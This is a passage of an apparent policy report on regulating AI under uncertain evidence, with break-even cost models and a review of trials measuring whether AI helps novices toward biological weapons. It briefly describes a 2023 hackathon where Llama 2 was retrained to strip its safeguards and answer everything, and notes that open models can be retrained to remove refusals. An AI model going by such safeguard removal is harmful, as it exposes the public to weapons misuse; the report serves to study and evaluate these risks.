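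- They should strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as checks by the companies that sell biological materials.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 statement in February 2025, five months before the Science article. They think policymakers who wait for evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because the evidence is lopsided. Companies' money and secrecy are part of the reason, but some of the biases Casper and colleagues describe would exist even if nobody had a stake in the results.

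Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop insulting a group of people and check that it has stopped, but the model may still associate that group with bad things in ways that are much harder to detect. Most researchers come from a few countries, and Western work on fairness tends to focus on race and gender, so it may miss caste discrimination in India. Past success is also weak evidence against a failure that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

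Casper and colleagues also claim that demands for more evidence serve people who profit from delay. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The three sound alike, but people who sincerely think the evidence is weak would use the same words, so the resemblance is poor evidence of bad faith.

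The comparison with tobacco also leaves out a possible industry motive. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, largely agrees with Casper and colleagues, but adds that AI companies may overstate risks so that regulators depend on them for guidance. Transformer suggested that a better way to recognise a delaying tactic is to ask people who want more evidence what findings would persuade them to act. The 2024 statement fell short here because it called for a blueprint but proposed no triggers.

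### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose requiring different standards of evidence for different kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules can produce the missing evidence.

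American chemicals law shows what can happen otherwise. As it stood in 2013, the law did not require companies to provide data on their chemicals' toxicity, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could ask for the data. *EPA's Chemical Testing Program*, a 1991 GAO report, found that the agency had received test results on only 22 chemicals in the law's first 15 years. By 2009 the agency had issued rules to control just five existing chemicals, according to a GAO summary from that year.

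Under the same law, a US court allowed the EPA to order tests at a lower probability of risk than it would need for a restriction. The agency still needed more than a "mere hunch", according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*. AI legislators could likewise require less evidence for testing than for restrictions.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and institutions that governments could adopt without deciding which AI risks are real. They include a government institute, a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Several require companies to keep records, such as descriptions of their security measures and plans for shutting a model down.

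The law needs to require record-keeping because companies have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly warn engineers not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, so a company that had avoided looking for dangers would stand out.

They checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025:

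| | Goals met in full | Goals met in part |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| UK | 1 | 0 |
| US | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 |

These counts leave out measures that were only proposals, which is why Brazil has none. The one goal that Canada, the UK and the US each met was having a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' records, and none fully required independent risk assessments. The table is out of date for California, where SB 53 now requires incident reports and protects some whistleblowers.

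### What the authors disclosed

The 2024 statement left out the company ties of five authors. Joelle Pineau was then at Meta, and the other four were company co-founders: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (Probabl).

The Science article discloses far more. A note at the end lists the ties of Li, Liang and Stoica, and some that Casper and colleagues hadn't mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for Nvidia. Going by the note, at least eight of the 20 authors had ties to companies.

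But the note has no entry for Pineau or Varoquaux. Pineau had announced a departure from Meta at the end of May (Associated Press, 2025), two months before the article came out. Two weeks after it came out, Hemmadi (2025) reported that Pineau was joining Cohere, an AI start-up, as chief AI officer. A list of current jobs could properly omit both positions, but readers would have wanted to know about the Meta job. The omission of Varoquaux is harder to explain. In an earlier post, *Promoting open source from Inria to Probabl*, Varoquaux described having financial interests in Probabl as a founder. Unless those had ended, they belonged in the note.

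### How far the two papers agree

By July 2025 the two groups wanted much the same policies, including more disclosure by companies, outside testing, incident reports and legal protection for researchers. The Science article cites Casper and colleagues when it warns that people have misused evidence-based policy, and it no longer includes the line about "highly committal policy".

The two papers disagree more about whether to compel companies. The Science article asks governments to "incentivize" testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require independent assessments. The Science article also warns against relying entirely on training compute to decide whom a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but think it is good enough for a process rule, where a mistake means that a company does unnecessary paperwork.

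Neither paper says how much evidence would justify a ban. The Science article leaves the link between evidence and action largely to future work.

### A break-even probability

A simple model makes the choice clearer. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. If it is, waiting does harm D, over and above what the rule would have cost. If it isn't, acting produces a needless rule that costs C. The expected loss from waiting is p × D, and the expected loss from acting first is (1 − p) × C. Acting first is better when

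p > C / (C + D)

Suppose C is 4 and D is 50, in billions of dollars or any other unit. The break-even probability is then 4/54, or about 7%. An official who thinks the danger has a 10% chance of being real should therefore act, even though the rule will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If it does, that alone won't show that the decision was wrong.

The answer changes with the kind of rule:

| Rule | Break-even probability |
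|---|---|
| Basic case | 7% |
| Lawmakers can't easily repeal it, so a needless rule costs five times as much | 29% |
| It prevents only half the harm | 15% |
| It prevents only a tenth of the harm | 74% |
| It produces evidence worth 2, whether or not the danger is real | 4% |

A rule that is hard to repeal has a larger C. In this example, C rises from 4 to 20, which raises the threshold to 20/70, or 29%. This is a good reason for expiry dates and scheduled reviews, such as the yearly review in SB 53.

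If a rule prevents only part of the harm, the break-even probability is the basic figure divided by the share it prevents. If that share is below about 7%, the rule costs more than it saves even when the danger is certain.

If a rule yields information worth V, the break-even probability falls to (C − V) / (C + D). When V is at least as large as C, the break-even is zero or less, so the official doesn't need to know p.

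The model also treats waiting as one decision, when lawmakers can wait a year and look again. How much they lose by waiting depends on how quickly they learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through the same problem for climate policy. Waiting can be best when knowledge improves fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. The choice is harder for AI because both learning and change may be fast. Officials learned a lot about AI hacking in a year, but the AI models also improved a lot in that year.

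### What the sceptics get right

Anyone can make the model recommend almost any rule by choosing a large enough D. With C at 4 and D at 4 million, the break-even probability is about one in a million, and few people could prove that a danger is less likely than that.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre on existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms work this way, treating many false alarms as heart attacks so that they miss few real ones. Price grants that the principle could forbid nearly everything if tiny probabilities counted, but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

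Arvind Narayanan, one of the Science authors, and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, don't trust those probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that human extinction caused by AI resembles no past event and that nobody has a tested theory for calculating its likelihood. They discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chance of such an extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. With a break-even of 7%, an official's decision would depend on which expert they asked.

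Forecasters' track records are little help in judging their estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster.

Stakes can affect estimates too, as Price's account of the Challenger disaster illustrates. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual chance at about one in 100. Using the managers' figure as p would have made nearly any safety delay look wasteful.

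The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden on people who dismiss a catastrophe, because they would do the most damage if they were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, because a government should be able to justify its restrictions to reasonable people who disagree. Judging by the model, each side seems right about a different kind of rule. Sceptics should have to show that the danger is negligible if a rule has only minor drawbacks, but if the drawbacks are severe, its supporters should have to show that the danger is likely or enormous and that the rule would reduce it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work critics of precaution often cite, accepts "a large margin of safety" for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can determine.

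A huge D also magnifies any damage the rule itself does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who may build powerful AI would make society depend on a few models, so one flaw could spread everywhere. If a rule might cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one, officials have to know which effect is bigger, and a larger D doesn't help them find out. Opponents of a rule face the same problem. A reader of the essay on probabilities asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk when they thought the risk too uncertain to estimate.

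Their other worry is that early rules can freeze business models and product categories before anyone knows which ones work, which may benefit established companies. If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the rule, while one with $20 million spends 10%. Companies that benefit from a rule will also lobby to keep it, which makes it harder to repeal. In the model, both effects make C larger. California's revenue test reduces the problem.

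### A reporting duty

Suppose a law requires AI companies to test their models for a dangerous ability and report what they find. Testing and reporting don't prevent harm by themselves, so the law's value depends on whether the reports lead to better decisions.

Take an official who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. That is below the break-even of 7%, so without reports the official waits, at an expected loss of

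0.05 × 50 = 2.5

Assume that the reports would reveal a real danger 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, and that the official would restrict the models only after an alarm. The expected loss is now

(0.05 × 0.4 × 50) + (0.95 × 0.1 × 4) = 1.38

The first term covers dangers that the reports miss, and the second covers needless restrictions after false alarms. The value of the reports is the difference, about 1.1. If the reporting duty imposes a burden of 0.2, it is well worth having, even though the restriction itself wasn't yet justified.

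With these numbers, the duty is worth imposing once p is above about 2%. Above about 15%, it is no longer enough, because the official should restrict the models even if the report is reassuring. So a reporting duty needs some evidence, but much less than a restriction does. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which is probably true of one form but less obviously true of 15 duties together.

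The quality of the reports matters more than the paperwork. If companies choose favourable tests and the reports reveal a real danger only 20% of the time, the reports are worth 0.12, less than they cost. Lawmakers who want evidence from a reporting duty therefore have to pay for someone to check the reports, or they may keep getting reports that reassure them but miss real dangers.

Even sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor support well-designed duties of this kind. They list transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection among policies that would help however AI develops.

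### A ban

A ban is much harder to justify. Suppose it costs 40 and the danger, if real, would do 54 of harm. Even a perfectly effective ban would be worthwhile only if the probability that the danger is real were above 40/54, or 74%. If the ban prevented only half the harm, because developers in other countries continued, it would never be worthwhile. But if the disaster were a hundred times worse, the same half-effective ban would be worthwhile at any probability above 1.5%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about a ban because they have different disasters in mind.

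The case for the June ban on Fable and Mythos looks weak by this reasoning. Since other models could produce the same demonstration, withdrawing Anthropic's could prevent only a small part of the harm. In the ban's favour, it lasted only 18 days, which limited the disruption, and it ended with a better safeguard. A deadline for fixing the safeguard might have achieved the same result without taking the models away from network defenders.

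In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say a measure needs stronger justification if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, if it restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. The June ban did all three. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own software flaws. They admit that the US government has been slow to do this, which weakens it as an alternative.

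A demanding standard for bans can block action against a well-established danger. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all products containing asbestos, which people had long known to be extremely toxic. To justify the ban, the agency had to show that no less burdensome measure would be enough. A federal court set the ban aside because the agency had not properly considered the alternatives.

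### Rules that tighten as evidence arrives

Lawmakers can also control how fast companies proceed. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator and a company that learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. In their model, expansion can't be reversed. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success.

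They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period that changes as new information arrives. The company may always go slower, for instance to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and in the model society can then expect to do at least as well. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the limit later, which isn't true of the other policies that do equally well in the worst case. But the proof assumes that there is only one company and that the regulator can measure the expansion and enforce the cap. Measurement and enforcement would be much harder with rival companies in several countries.

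A full pause raises the same question of timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. A government that uses up political support on an early pause may therefore regret it.

If-then rules are a cruder version of the same idea. Legislators decide in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, its developer must have certain safeguards. Until then, companies only have to plan and test. This brings back the problem of who runs the tests, since a company that dislikes the safeguards has a reason not to find the ability. Transformer also argued in 2024 that it was too early to write specific triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them.

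Governments could at least create the power to act before they need it. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the institutions, legal powers and sources of information to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock expect this to take years. If legislators start only when a model crosses a danger line, and the law takes another two years, as Transformer supposed, companies will have released several more generations of models before it takes effect.

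## Trials of AI help with biological weapons, and what policy made of them

The fear that a chatbot could help people with little training make a biological weapon has already progressed from alarming demonstrations to controlled trials, government orders and company safeguards. AI companies, think tanks and non-profits have run experiments on this since 2023, but officials and companies have usually had to decide what to do before the best evidence arrived.

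### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a dangerous task. Researchers usually divide participants into two groups at random. Both groups may use the internet, but only one also gets the AI. Random assignment should make the groups similar in ability, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

The internet-only group lets researchers measure marginal risk, since a lot of biology is already in textbooks, papers and videos.

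Researchers can't ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they use a stand-in task, such as taking a written test, writing a plan for experts to grade, or doing laboratory work with harmless materials. Graders shouldn't know which participants had AI help. Trained biologists have less left to learn than novices, who are far more common, so a result for one group may not hold for the other.

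Small studies can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 7% of people succeed with the internet alone and AI doubles that rate. With 20 people in each group, researchers would expect one or two successes without AI and about three with it, a gap that luck often produces. A null result, meaning no difference distinguishable from luck, is therefore reassuring only if the study had a good chance of detecting a difference that mattered.

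### The demonstrations of 2023

In June 2023 a group at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers were worrying, but the students might have found the same information with an ordinary search. The exercise had no control group to test this, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

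The next month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate hearing that AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a biological attack within two to three years. He based this on the company's work with biosecurity experts, and the company kept most of that work confidential.

In October, researchers held a hackathon with two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download. One version had its normal safeguards, and the other had been retrained to answer everything. The retrained version gave some participants much more dangerous information. This showed that people can strip the safeguards from an open model. But the hackathon again had no group that used only the internet, so it didn't show that the model was more useful than an internet search.

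President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month. It defined the models of concern partly by whether they would make it much easier for non-experts to make such weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. It also started work on screening orders for synthetic DNA and told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models.

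No controlled trial had yet found that AI made a difference. But the order mainly asked companies to report and officials to investigate, which takes much less evidence to justify than a ban.

### Two null results in January 2024

The first trials with a proper comparison came out three months after the order. The think tank RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers, and each team planned one of four fictional attacks, according to Walsh (2024). All the teams could use the internet. For each scenario, two teams could also use a chatbot, each a different one.

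Experts then scored the plans. Gupta and colleagues quote a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the observed one 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, since the study only tested planning. The study also had so few teams that it could have missed a fairly large effect.

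OpenAI's larger study, published the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of the participants could use GPT-4 while answering questions about creating a biological threat, and the biologists with access used a version that would answer dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the effect as mild at most.

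Gary Marcus, the critic who testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, objected that the biologists' gain would have been statistically significant if OpenAI hadn't corrected for testing many outcomes. The correction, also used in Meta's election studies, is good practice but makes real effects harder to detect, and a company benefits when a study of its product's dangers misses them.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the report on open weights that Biden's order had requested. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restricting them later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That was a fair reading of the trials, which had removed much of the case for immediate restrictions but had tested only models from 2023.

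### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic ran a trial before it released Claude Opus 4. Roughly ten people in each group had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Gupta and colleagues list this among earlier results as a 2.53-fold uplift.

Anthropic estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but the company decided that this was too close and released the model with stricter protections, including filters for dangerous biology questions and better security against theft of the weights. It said it could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, but had not established that it did.

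Anthropic was right not to wait for a five-fold uplift, because the trial could not have shown one. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with AI help would have been only a four-fold uplift. The trial was also too small to give a precise ratio.

Anthropic's decision is one of the clearest examples of a company acting on an uplift study. It also shows that a company can act on little evidence when the measure is a filter it can later loosen. In July 2025 OpenAI also acted as a precaution, applying stricter biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

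### A trial in a real laboratory

The participants in these studies all answered questions or wrote plans. Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether AI would help novices with the physical work, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, four hours a day for up to eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials but required many of the skills needed to build a virus. An independent statistician assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

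| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a reduction in success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

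Experts had expected AI to help much more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for their forecasts. The median forecast was that 12% of the trial's participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the work best.

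The null result is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests, because few people in either group succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which would have given it a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With success rates as low as those observed, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had nearly doubled success from 6.6% to about 12%.

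Take an official who beforehand thought it equally likely that AI had this effect or none. A test with 36% power misses the effect 64% of the time, and it correctly reports no effect about 95% of the time. After a null result, the official's belief in the effect should be

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40

or 40%, down from 50%. With 90% power it would have fallen to about 10%. The actual counts, slightly lower with AI than without, justify a somewhat bigger drop than this sum allows, but they still can't exclude a doubling.

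The forecasters revised their estimates by about the right amount. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

### Why the tests give different answers

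The studies measured different things, so their results can look contradictory. By early 2025, one OpenAI model had beaten 94% of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by a member of the trial team (METR, 2026). Yet in the laboratory, novices with access to such models did no better on the main outcome than novices without it.

A written test measures how well a model answers questions that an expert has already worked out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. But the models alone often did better than the novices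 using them, who lost some of the benefit because they didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust.

Planning exercises also require judgment, since participants have to combine many answers into one plan. But nobody carries out the plan, so experts have to guess whether it would work. In laboratory trials, participants have to do the work themselves and notice when something has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

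A lack of laboratory skill will not necessarily stop novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' chats and notebooks from one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the original count had made poor hands-on skills seem to be the main cause of failure.

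By the new count, only 29 people began the physical work with the right materials and method. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% by the old count. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the AI's errors clearly explain part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these errors.

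For this reason, a null result with an old model is weak evidence about a new one. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and another six months passed before publication. Before the new analysis of the transcripts, the forecasters expected only a small change, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have been published, so nobody knows whether the better advice leads to more success.

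Written tests are quick enough to keep up with new models, but have lost much of their value. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, though some hard ones still do. When models scored below experts, companies could use the tests as evidence of safety. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so companies now need slower, more expensive studies to find out whether it is.

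The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with what donors now give to AI safety. In its essay, METR says the bigger obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, since this one took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can still be trusted, and says companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

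### Later trials by Amazon and Reflection AI

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial for Amazon, with 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and used a model that Amazon had not yet released. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and others planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second.

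Amazon's team set a strict rule for "material" uplift. The model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans. Its help met that rule for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the AI-assisted biology cases. A model can evidently explain biology well without much improving a novice's plan.

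Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters to address the radiological finding. In a second round of tests, the model no longer met the rule. An official would want outsiders to repeat those tests, but the study served the purpose of uplift research by finding a specific problem in time for Amazon to fix it before release.

Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, describes a planning trial with 20 people in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. Even that difference was not statistically significant, which shows how little a trial of 20 people can establish.

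### Company thresholds in late 2026

Most large AI companies now promise stricter safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of danger in biology, but they define that level differently. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's framework refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

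Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with weapons. The lower one covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and in September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one covers novel weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability in advance.

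Trials with novices are of little use for the higher line, because a novice is unlikely to invent a new weapon. Companies have begun to test experts instead. In a trial of Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with AI scored an average of 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, though no plan was fully workable. There seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps experts in a laboratory, which is probably the most important gap in this research.

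Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn the companies' different wordings into one number that outsiders could check. They start from

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and compare the total with and without AI. They could produce a rough figure for cyberattacks. For biology, they decided that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

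An uplift study usually uses a stand-in task to measure something related to the chance that an attempt to build a biological weapon would succeed. It doesn't measure whether more people would try if they thought AI would help them, and nobody knows how to convert a better score on a plan into a higher chance of a working weapon. Companies' risk thresholds therefore depend heavily on their own judgment, and outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed one because companies often rely on private tests.

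### The dispute over open weights

Uplift studies matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. METR accepts in its essay that a company might release a closed model, learn from a later trial that its safeguards are too weak and then strengthen them. The risk during the few months before the fix may be tolerable, but a trial after release would come too late for an open model.

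People who download a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, as the 2023 hackathon showed. Anterola and colleagues therefore assume that the same ability can do more harm in an open model than in one available only through a company's servers. Their figures for this difference are illustrative, so its size remains unknown.

Supporters of open models reply that a new model should be compared with what people can already download. OpenAI used this argument when it released open-weight models in August 2025. It first retrained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology, then reported that the result was only slightly more capable than existing open models and fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold.

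The argument is sound for a single release, but it can mislead if every developer uses it. If each new open model adds 20% to what the previous one could do, each looks harmless by comparison, yet after five releases the total increase is

1.2^5 = 2.5

or two and a half times. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021, avoids this. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 shows the weakness of a moving one. It can help to show that Beam adds little to the danger from Kimi, but it says nothing about how much Kimi added. Beam's low score may also partly reflect refusals, which somebody could train away.

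US policy has moved towards open models, although no trial has settled how much AI helps with biological weapons. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 while the laboratory trial was still under way, encouraged open-weight models. It also called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This screening makes open models somewhat safer, because an attacker with such a model would still need materials.

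### Whether the results followed the sponsors

Trials that find AI helps with biological weapons tend to benefit companies that keep their model weights private. These companies can add filters and ban users, so they can follow rules about this danger more easily than open developers can, though their filters also turn away legitimate biologists. Trials that find no significant effect help open developers, who have no good way to add safeguards after release.

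Biosecurity groups and their funders find it easier to justify their work when the danger looks serious. Contractors benefit from continued concern too. Signature Science (2026), for example, designs uplift tests for a living. The main trials don't fit these interests very well:

| Study | Who ran or funded it | Task | Effect of AI in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | RAND | Planning | None detected |
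| OpenAI, 2024 | Closed-model company | Written questions | Small, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Closed-model company | Planning | 2.53-fold |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Industry body, biosecurity funder and a foundation | Laboratory work | None detected on the main outcome |
| Zhang, 2026 | Staff of Scale AI and SecureBio, among others | Problems on a computer | 4.16-fold |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Amazon | Planning | No material uplift |

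RAND got a null result although Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about biological catastrophes, was funding its work on AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic, both closed-model companies, got different results, and Amazon published evidence that its own model could help with a radiological weapon. The kind of task explains these results better than the sponsor does. The effect was largest for problems on a computer, smaller for planning, and smallest for laboratory work.

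The laboratory trial's funders had opposing interests. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, might have preferred reassuring results, while Sentinel Bio supports work on biological threats. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers declare no competing interests, but they name the funders and describe their role.

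Different groups emphasised different parts of the same result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the null result but also points to a "positive trend". In the SecureBio essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. SecureBio also took part in the new analysis of the transcripts, which made the null result look less reassuring. That fits SecureBio's interests, but anyone with the notebooks could check the analysis's count of who used which materials.

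Sponsors probably have more influence through the rules for interpreting a trial. Anthropic tightened its safeguards after a small trial because it couldn't rule out danger. Amazon required a large, statistically significant effect in two separate comparisons before it would treat any uplift as material. A trial as small as Anthropic's would have had little chance of meeting Amazon's standard. Both rules are defensible, but a company that chooses its own rule can affect which safeguards follow from the same data.

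The table also leaves out any results that companies didn't publish. Meta reported in 2024 that its open-weight Llama 3 gave people planning attacks no significant help. Its documentation for Llama 4, released the following year, mentions an uplift trial but gives no figures. Open-model companies have published so few trials that one withheld result could change the conclusions drawn from them.

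## Rules that protect research from those who fund it

Each safeguard deals with a particular distortion. If companies had to register every uplift trial and report its outcome, Meta could not have mentioned a trial of Llama 4 without giving the figures. But registration would not reveal whether a donor owns shares in Anthropic. The weakest safeguards only disclose an interest to readers, while the strongest take decisions away from the party that has it.

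### Disclosure

Researchers disclose their interests so that readers can allow for them. Readers do discount research when they see a conflict of interest, but they don't know how much to discount it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that differed in rigor and in who had paid for them. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as sloppy ones.

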